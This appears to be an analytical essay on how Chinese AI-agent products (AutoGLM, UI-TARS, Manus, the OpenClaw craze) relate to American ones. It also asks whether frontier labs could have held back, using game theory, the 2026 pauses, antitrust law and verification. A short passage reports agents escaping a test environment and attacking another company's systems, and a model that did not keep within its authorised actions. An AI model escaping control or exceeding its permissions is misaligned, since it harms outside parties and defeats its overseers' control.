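AutoGLM wasn't fully independent, though. Liu and colleagues cite the success of OpenAI's o1 as a reason to expect more from reinforcement learning. They also took their OpenTable test from Agent Q, an earlier web agent, which is why a Chinese lab tested its agent on an American restaurant-booking site. OpenAI used the same site to demonstrate Operator three months later. Zhipu can't have copied that demonstration, but the resemblance shows how much of the field's work was shared.

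### UI-TARS

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, published a computer-use model in January 2025, within days of Operator's launch. Qin, Ye and colleagues (*UI-TARS*, 2025) trained it on about 50 billion tokens and used hundreds of virtual machines to collect practice runs. That work takes longer than a few days, so the model can't have been a response to Operator's launch.

UI-TARS may partly have been a response to Anthropic, which had released computer use three months earlier, though we don't know when ByteDance began the project. Qin and colleagues cite Anthropic's product and compare UI-TARS with it. On OSWorld, UI-TARS scored 24.6 percent with up to 50 steps, compared with 22.0 percent for Claude. With a limit of 15 steps, the scores were 22.7 and 14.9 percent.

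UI-TARS uses a single model to plan and click, whereas Zhipu's AutoGLM separates the two tasks. The UI-TARS model takes a screenshot as input and generates a written thought, followed by an action. ByteDance also trained it on its own mistakes, using annotators to mark the step where an attempt went wrong and supply a correct one. Training then made the correct step more likely than the wrong one. Since the two systems divide the work differently, neither company seems to have copied the other's design.

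The two teams were still connected, because several UI-TARS researchers and many AutoGLM researchers came from Tsinghua. ByteDance also built UI-TARS on Qwen2-VL, an open model made by its rival Alibaba. UI-TARS was an open-source model for developers, so it is better evidence that ByteDance could build an agent than that it felt compelled to sell one.

### Manus

According to ChinaTalk's *Manus*, the makers of Manus launched it on 6 March 2025 and called it the world's first general-purpose AI agent. They claimed that it beat OpenAI's deep research on GAIA, a test for AI assistants. Users needed an invitation code, and sellers reportedly advertised codes for 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) or more, though it isn't clear that anybody paid.

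Butterfly Effect, a start-up backed by the Chinese technology company Tencent, made Manus, according to AI News. According to The Decoder (2025), co-founder Ji Yichao said that Manus ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and that it wouldn't exist without open-source software.

Experts disagreed about how much Manus had added. Quartz quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thought DeepSeek had reproduced what American labs could already do, while Manus was "actually advancing the frontier". Alexander Doria, co-founder of a French AI lab, liked the interface but considered Manus a workflow that did little beyond what Claude could already do.

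Both views can be partly right. Manus came out four months before ChatGPT agent and ten months before Claude Cowork, so its makers didn't copy the idea of a general work agent from either product. But an American model provided most of its ability to do the work. Like OpenClaw, Manus shows that agents are easy to build on capable models, but it doesn't show that China would have produced such models by itself.

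Manus also became less Chinese. By December 2025 it had staff in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and its paid plans ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Sacra. Its location mattered because Anthropic had restricted access for companies headquartered in China, as Sacra's *Manus at $90M/year* notes. In spring 2026, Chinese authorities blocked a foreign takeover of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. The policy summary *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* interprets this as a sign that Beijing now regards agents as strategically sensitive.

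### Coding tools and phones

Chinese coding agents show more obvious signs of borrowing. ByteDance's code editor, Trae, launched in January 2025 with free access to Claude and GPT-4o. In July 2025, Alibaba released Qwen Code, a terminal agent adapted from Google's open-source Gemini CLI. Google had followed Anthropic in releasing a terminal agent a month earlier, so Qwen Code was at least two steps removed from the original decision to build one. Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, released its own coding tool, Kimi Code, in January 2026.

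Phone agents are more distinctive. In December 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released a phone whose built-in assistant could operate other companies' apps. Phones suit Chinese agents because people in China do so much in a few large apps, such as WeChat. China's internet regulator put mobile assistants first when it listed the main kinds of agent product in May 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026). If Chinese labs had only been copying American ones, we would expect more browser agents and fewer phone agents.

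### The OpenClaw craze

The largest wave of Chinese agents came in March 2026 and started with OpenClaw, a program from Austria. Peter Steinberger had first released it under the name Clawd, a pun on Claude. Chinese users called running it "raising lobsters". Nearly 1,000 people came to an event in Shenzhen where Tencent's engineers installed it for them, according to China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw's China frenzy* (2026).

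Companies moved just as fast. Within weeks, Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, JD and Tencent let their cloud customers set up OpenClaw with one click. Tencent and Zhipu announced products based on it on the same day, according to Liberal.gr's *Οι κινεζικές tech εταιρείες στρέφονται μαζικά στο OpenClaw*, a Greek summary of a CNBC report. In mid-March, Baidu introduced a family of "lobsters" for computers, phones and smart speakers, and Alibaba previewed Wukong, which coordinates several agents for office work, as CNA's *Chinese tech giants wade into OpenClaw frenzy* reported. Tencent then added an OpenClaw contact to WeChat. The News International's *Tencent unveils OpenClaw AI inside WeChat as China’s tech battle intensifies* calls this a direct response to its rivals' launches.

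Together, the Chinese agent launches provide little more evidence of inevitability than one launch would. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment* reports that dozens of companies released similar tools within a few weeks, often by building OpenClaw into their own products. The launches shared their timing, their idea and much of their code, so the correlation between them was close to 1.

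Much of the rush was probably herding. Weijin Research's *China is Devouring OpenClaw Raw* compares it to early 2025, when chipmakers hurried to support DeepSeek's R1 model and local governments followed. A column in the Taipei Times (2026) attributes much of the excitement to fear of missing out and reports that people who had charged to install OpenClaw were soon charging to remove it.

The companies also had sound reasons to join in. According to Tech Buzz China Insider, an OpenClaw agent checks for work every 30 minutes and uses 10 to 50 times as much computing power as an ordinary chat. Cloud companies sell computing power, so they would want such customers whatever their rivals did, and a one-click installer costs little to make.

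Some businesses also had a practical use for OpenClaw. China Innovation Watch reports that large Chinese companies have more than 150 computer systems on average, and that about 60 percent are old ones that other software can't easily connect to. OpenClaw can click through these systems' screens as a person would. It might take three to five minutes to export a report that an agent connected directly to the system could export in five seconds, but that is better than not automating the task at all.

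The size of the craze in China is easy to overstate. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a count of 85,000 active copies of OpenClaw in China and 48,900 in the United States in mid-March. China has about four times as many people, so by this count the United States had more than twice as many copies per person. By September it also had more copies in total. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) attributes the decline in China mainly to the difficulty of setting OpenClaw up and the cost of the tokens it used.

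The companies kept working on agents after OpenClaw faded. According to Cao's *AI work agents* (2026), Alibaba had released another work agent, MuleRun, in May, and in July it joined Ant, Baidu and Tencent in presenting work agents to business customers at a Shanghai conference. In late November, *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that workplace agents were spreading and credited OpenClaw with starting the boom, but the article came from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has reason to present a government priority as a success. Still, herding explains the choice of OpenClaw in March better than it explains the companies' continued interest in agents.

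| Date | Product | Signs of independence | Signs of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Zhipu AutoGLM | Own models, earlier agents, phone control | Drew on o1's example and American tests |
| Jan 2025 | ByteDance UI-TARS | Chinese base model, different design | Compared with Anthropic's computer use |
| Jan 2025 | ByteDance Trae | – | Offered Claude and GPT-4o |
| Mar 2025 | Manus | Earlier than comparable American work agents | Ran largely on Claude |
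| July 2025 | Alibaba Qwen Code | Own model | Adapted from Gemini CLI |
| Dec 2025 | ByteDance and ZTE phone | Assistant built into the phone | – |
| Jan 2026 | Moonshot Kimi Code | Own model | Terminal form already common |
| Mar 2026 | Tencent and Baidu "lobsters" | Links to WeChat and home devices | Used OpenClaw |
| Mar to May 2026 | Alibaba Wukong and MuleRun | Wukong works inside Alibaba's office app | Followed the OpenClaw craze |

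### State plans and the search for revenue

The Chinese government wants companies to build agents. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70 percent "penetration" by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to the translation in CSET's *Opinions of the State Council* (2025). The United States Studies Centre notes that the government hasn't explained how it will measure this. Since the target combines agents with devices, sales of new phones might contribute much of the increase.

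This plan can't explain the first Chinese agents, because AutoGLM, UI-TARS and Manus all came out before it, but it may well have encouraged the later ones. Semafor's *AI agents take off in China* (2026) reports that in March 2026 local governments were offering support for OpenClaw while other authorities warned about its security. A company that launches an agent to please officials isn't necessarily responding to customers or rivals, so state support makes the 2026 launches weaker evidence that competition made them necessary.

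Three Chinese government bodies issued the first national guidelines on agents in May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates them and describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". The guidelines distinguish decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those an agent may make alone. Agents in sensitive industries may need testing and registration, while companies mostly check office agents themselves. The guidelines also promote domestic chips and operating systems, which should make future Chinese agents less dependent on American technology.

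In November 2026, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and others signed a convention on agents. One of its eight commitments is to speed up the use of agents in industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

Chinese labs also badly needed revenue. They had been in a price war since May 2024, when Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97 percent and Baidu made two of its models free. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the Shanghai start-up MiniMax lost $1.8 billion on revenue of $79 million. Agents offered labs a way to earn more because they use so many tokens. According to China Innovation Watch, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model earned more in 20 days than the company had earned in all of 2025.

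MiniMax and Zhipu had both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and investors pushed up their shares before the companies' financial reports confirmed the new demand. Tech Buzz China Insider regards this as a sensible response to real demand. But it also means a Chinese lab could raise its share price with an agent before anyone knew how much the agent would earn, much as American labs raised money on forecasts.

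### How many independent cases does China add?

Chinese agent products probably add one or two independent cases. AutoGLM is the clearest, because Zhipu already had its own models, a history of work on agents and a working product when Anthropic announced computer use. UI-TARS is only partly independent, since ByteDance chose a different design but had three months to learn from Anthropic. Manus provides some independent evidence for the idea of a general work agent but very little for the technology. The products of March 2026 provide almost no independent evidence.

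These cases support the claim that some firm would have built agents. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had kept publishing research and selling access to their models but had decided not to launch agents, Zhipu would almost certainly have released AutoGLM anyway, and Butterfly Effect could still have built Manus. If the American labs had also stopped developing better models, it is much harder to say what would have happened. Chinese labs might have built useful agents several years later, or they might have taken the lead themselves.

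The Chinese evidence is much weaker support for the claim that every lab had to launch. Baidu launched its lobsters to recover lost ground, but according to CNA it had lost that ground in chatbots. Tencent responded to its rivals' agents, but it could connect OpenClaw to WeChat at little risk. DeepSeek became China's most famous lab in 2025 because of its models and a free chatbot, not an agent product. It is an imperfect counterexample because a hedge fund pays for it and it needs customers less than Zhipu or MiniMax does.

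## Could the labs have held back, alone or together?

A leading AI lab could hold back for a few weeks, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. Neither tried to do without agents, so nobody knows how much that would have hurt them. Whether labs could have held back for longer depends on how much a lab gains by launching while its rivals wait, and how much it loses by waiting while they launch.

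### Three games with the same result

Suppose two labs each choose whether to launch an agent or hold back. The table gives the payoffs in three standard games from game theory, in invented units of commercial value.

| Game | Both hold back | Only one launches | Both launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 5 for the launcher, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| Stag hunt | 4 each | 3 for the launcher, 0 for the other | 2 each |
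| Harmony | 2 each | 4 for the launcher, 1 for the other | 3 each |

In all three games, two launches are a Nash equilibrium, so neither lab can do better by changing only its own decision. If the other lab launches, holding back reduces a lab's payoff from 2 to 0 in the first two games and from 3 to 1 in harmony. Someone who sees only the launches therefore can't tell which game the labs were playing, although the prospects for restraint differ greatly among them.

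In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by launching, whether or not its rival launches. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival launches. Both labs would still prefer 3 each to 2 each, so they have a reason to agree to hold back. But each would gain 2 by breaking the agreement, so the penalty for breaking it must be greater than 2. If the labs catch only half of all violations, the penalty must be greater than 4.

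Labs that face the same choice repeatedly can also punish each other for breaking an agreement. A lab that breaks it gains 2 once, then loses 1 in every later round because both labs now launch. It does better to keep the agreement if it expects more than two later rounds. The threat of punishment does little to deter a lab that thinks whoever builds self-improving AI first will win permanently, because it expects no later rounds.

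The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each could catch a hare alone. A lab that expects its rival to hold back gets 4 by doing the same and only 3 by launching, so it has no reason to cheat. It launches only if it doubts the other lab. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, a lab should hold back when:

4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above two-thirds. The labs need no penalty, only enough assurance about each other.

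In a harmony game, each lab does better by launching, whatever the other does, and both prefer two launches to none. This could happen if agents bring in so many new customers that every lab gains. Both labs would lose money by agreeing to hold back, so neither has a commercial reason to do it. Restraint for the public's sake would probably require a law.

We can't tell from these numbers whether a lab that held back alone would go out of business or just earn less. Launching was a competitive necessity only if holding back would have caused a very large loss, and the order of the payoffs doesn't show how large the loss would be.

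### A race over precautions

In these games, launching is a yes-or-no choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models a race in which every team builds AI and chooses only how careful to be.

Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, they don't care who wins, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

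Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. They all choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

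*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Disaster if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility between them both increase the danger here. More surprisingly, so does information about rivals' progress. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead, whereas a team that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to.

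On 30 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, explain the decision in *People must remain in control of the future*. They hoped other labs would use it to set shared limits. In the race model, publishing such figures makes things worse unless the labs also reach an agreement.

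The model assumes that one winner takes everything, which doesn't describe the market for agents very well, since Claude Code and Codex both grew in 2026. The model better describes a race to build AI that can design its own successors, if the first lab to do so really would gain a decisive lead.

### Firms that stayed out of a market

No frontier lab is known to have decided against launching agents. The closest evidence comes from firms that skipped other products, moved slowly or worked outside the market.

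The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools* reports that Anthropic deliberately stayed out of image, video and audio generation. Anthropic may have lost some consumers to ChatGPT as a result, though no figure is known, and in 2026 its revenue run rate overtook OpenAI's. So a lab could skip a product that its main rivals were launching and still do very well. But Anthropic could skip video partly because it was selling coding agents, so its success doesn't show that it could have skipped those.

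OpenAI's video app, Sora, briefly reached first place in Apple's App Store after its launch in September 2025, but its use then stopped growing. OpenAI closed the app in March 2026. *Inside OpenAI's super app plan* (Heath, 2026) describes the closure as a way to move resources to coding agents. OpenAI hasn't published what it lost by closing Sora, but it probably lost little, since usage was flat and the computing power was valuable elsewhere. OpenAI held back only in video, and doing so helped it build agents faster.

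Apple's slowness had a clearer financial cost. After repeatedly postponing a version of Siri that could act across apps, Apple agreed in January 2026 to base its models on Google's Gemini. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year, a small sum for a company that made more than $100 billion in profit in its 2025 financial year. But Apple makes most of its money from devices, so it could wait in a way that OpenAI or Anthropic could not.

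Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who led the paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI, which would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero started with about $30 million from donors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

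LawZero has no customers to lose, so its example doesn't show whether a commercial lab could do without agents. Researchers can choose to work on AI that isn't an agent, but LawZero's main drawback is that its budget is too small to train models as large as the frontier labs'.

### The pauses of 2026

The labs' own restraint in 2026 mostly followed accidents. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's briefing, reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning and work on its next model, Astra, and slowed other development. Anthropic had less serious incidents, and in August it said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

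OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

The American government also held models back. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

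Anthropic's delay in November was different because no accident caused it. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. The company also began waiting 14 days before using a new model for research on the next one's capabilities, and moved more than 100 people from capabilities work to safety and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic was also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

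| 2026 | Who acted | What they held back | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| June and July | US government | Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the full release of GPT-5.6 | Several weeks for the Anthropic models |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Not published |
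| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, but GPT-6.2 was in use by November |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until misuse detection improves |

It is hard to measure how much these pauses hurt the labs. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. It didn't visibly lose business customers that autumn, though a delayed model might take longer than that to affect sales.

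Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the six-week delay "very substantial", because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lab's lead is three months, six weeks is almost half of it. But in the first three families of agents, the later labs followed the first by seven to eighteen weeks, and all of them stayed in business. A late model matters more than a late product, since every product a lab sells depends on its models. However, UA.News notes that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, so the delay should set it back by less than six weeks.

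### Calls to slow down together

Many people inside the labs thought their companies could not safely slow down alone. In July, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 people. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan.

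*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed three steps. Labs would let outside evaluators work among their staff, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included China. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said Amodei's essay pointed towards the right path. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while it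 continued its safety work.

The launches continued. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that on 7 October Anthropic released a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface worldwide. Google announced its Gemini workplace agent the next day. According to Freedom Bunker, Google also released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

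These launches didn't break the labs' September promises, because Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He wanted labs to take enough time to make their models safe and have outsiders confirm it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A company could still sell agents under the rules he wanted Congress to pass, which would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, along with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one.

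Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Labs have done this with some models. A lab that withholds a model gives up sales but can still use it internally, including to develop better agents.

By early December, the labs were calling more loudly for limits than before, but governments had done little. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. The labs' only joint commitment was the voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September.

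Some critics thought the labs should not be the ones to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that competition made the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A company in the lead has more to gain if everyone slows down together. Karpf also wrote that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", since regulation changes which uses of a technology make money.

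### Which game were the labs playing?

Coding agents look most like a harmony game. Both Anthropic and OpenAI found many new customers for them, and neither is known to have proposed that they both hold back. The main reason to doubt this is that OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter. If low prices and free months of Codex used up most of what the labs gained, they might have been better off without coding agents, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

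The labs describe the race to build more capable models as closer to a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This fits a stag hunt, in which a lab keeps its word once it trusts the others, but a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say the same thing, because it would also prefer a joint pause to a race. The two kinds of lab would behave differently only later, when they had a chance to cheat.

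These statements are about the speed of frontier research, and they came long after the labs had launched agents. The labs' later wish for mutual restraint doesn't mean they launched Operator or Claude Code reluctantly. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently as agents and so offered less to study.

### Chinese rivals and open models

The most common objection to restraint is that China would catch up. Amodei estimates that American labs are only six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and he opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If the American labs all delayed by six weeks, they would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

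One reply is that the United States can slow China in other ways, such as restricting its access to chips. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and thinks it is larger than Amodei does. Another reply is that China could join an agreement, although Amodei warns, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, that such an agreement would have to deal with secret violations.

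The objection is weaker when applied to products. If American labs had kept improving their models without selling agents, they would not have immediately lost their technical lead. But they would have lost revenue that pays for research, and Chinese companies such as Zhipu could have sold agents to customers outside China, though export controls on chips would have limited how quickly those companies could grow.

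Open models are a harder problem because a company can't take a model back once it has published it for anyone to download, and a programmer can quickly add tools and a loop. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, argues that rules designed for a few large labs don't suit the many small custom models that businesses use. Safety advocates, by contrast, worry that people can strip the safeguards from downloadable models, according to Ya Libnan.

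A supporter of restraint can answer that someone must first train an open model, and only well-funded companies can afford to train the best ones. Restraint at that stage could limit how capable future agents become. By 2025 it could not have prevented simple agents, because suitable models were already available. Even if restraint only delays the most capable agents, as Mechanize claims, safety researchers may need the time.

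### Would an agreement be legal?

American antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead warns that a court could see a joint pause as an agreement to limit output.

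He examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other labs, which pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developer meets agreed safety conditions. The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves:

- If each lab decides for itself under public pressure, there is little risk, because there is no agreement.
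- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one lab's failed test still restricts another's output.
- If the labs sign a formal agreement with each other, the risk is high.

Safety may not be an adequate defence. A society of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

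In a prisoner's dilemma, labs need to monitor each other and punish cheating, but Felstead points out that monitoring and punishment also help to prove an illegal agreement. In a stag hunt, labs need only assurance that the others will cooperate, and they might get enough of it without a contract if Anthropic and OpenAI each made a separate public commitment.

Even that is legally uncertain. On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, citing the executives' public replies to Amodei as evidence of an illegal agreement. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs argue a joint slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions, but don't object to companies slowing down individually.

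They have a point, because companies that agree to hold back can profit at their customers' expense. The payoffs in the three games count only what the labs gain, so in the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs would be the same whether two labs that hold back together were protecting the public or running a cartel.

The simplest solution is a law that requires every lab to stop when a model becomes too dangerous, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Felstead, writing earlier in Lawfare, also suggested a narrow exemption for safety work, modelled on one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

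### Checking a rival's promise

Labs also need to know whether their rivals are keeping their promises. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Felstead recalls that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 call for a six-month pause from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, but no lab paused. He thinks no lab did so because none could be confident that the others would follow.

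Amodei's main answer is to embed evaluators in the labs, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. An evaluator with an employee's access could notice a training run that a lab hadn't disclosed. But Zvi reports that by December neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given evaluators all the access it had promised, partly because the labs wanted to protect their intellectual property.

A promise not to sell agents would be much easier to check than a promise not to train models, because a lab can train a model in secret but can't sell an agent to millions of people without its rivals noticing. If the labs had wanted to keep agents off the market in 2024, finding a legal way to agree and a reason to give up the sales would have been harder than checking that everyone complied.
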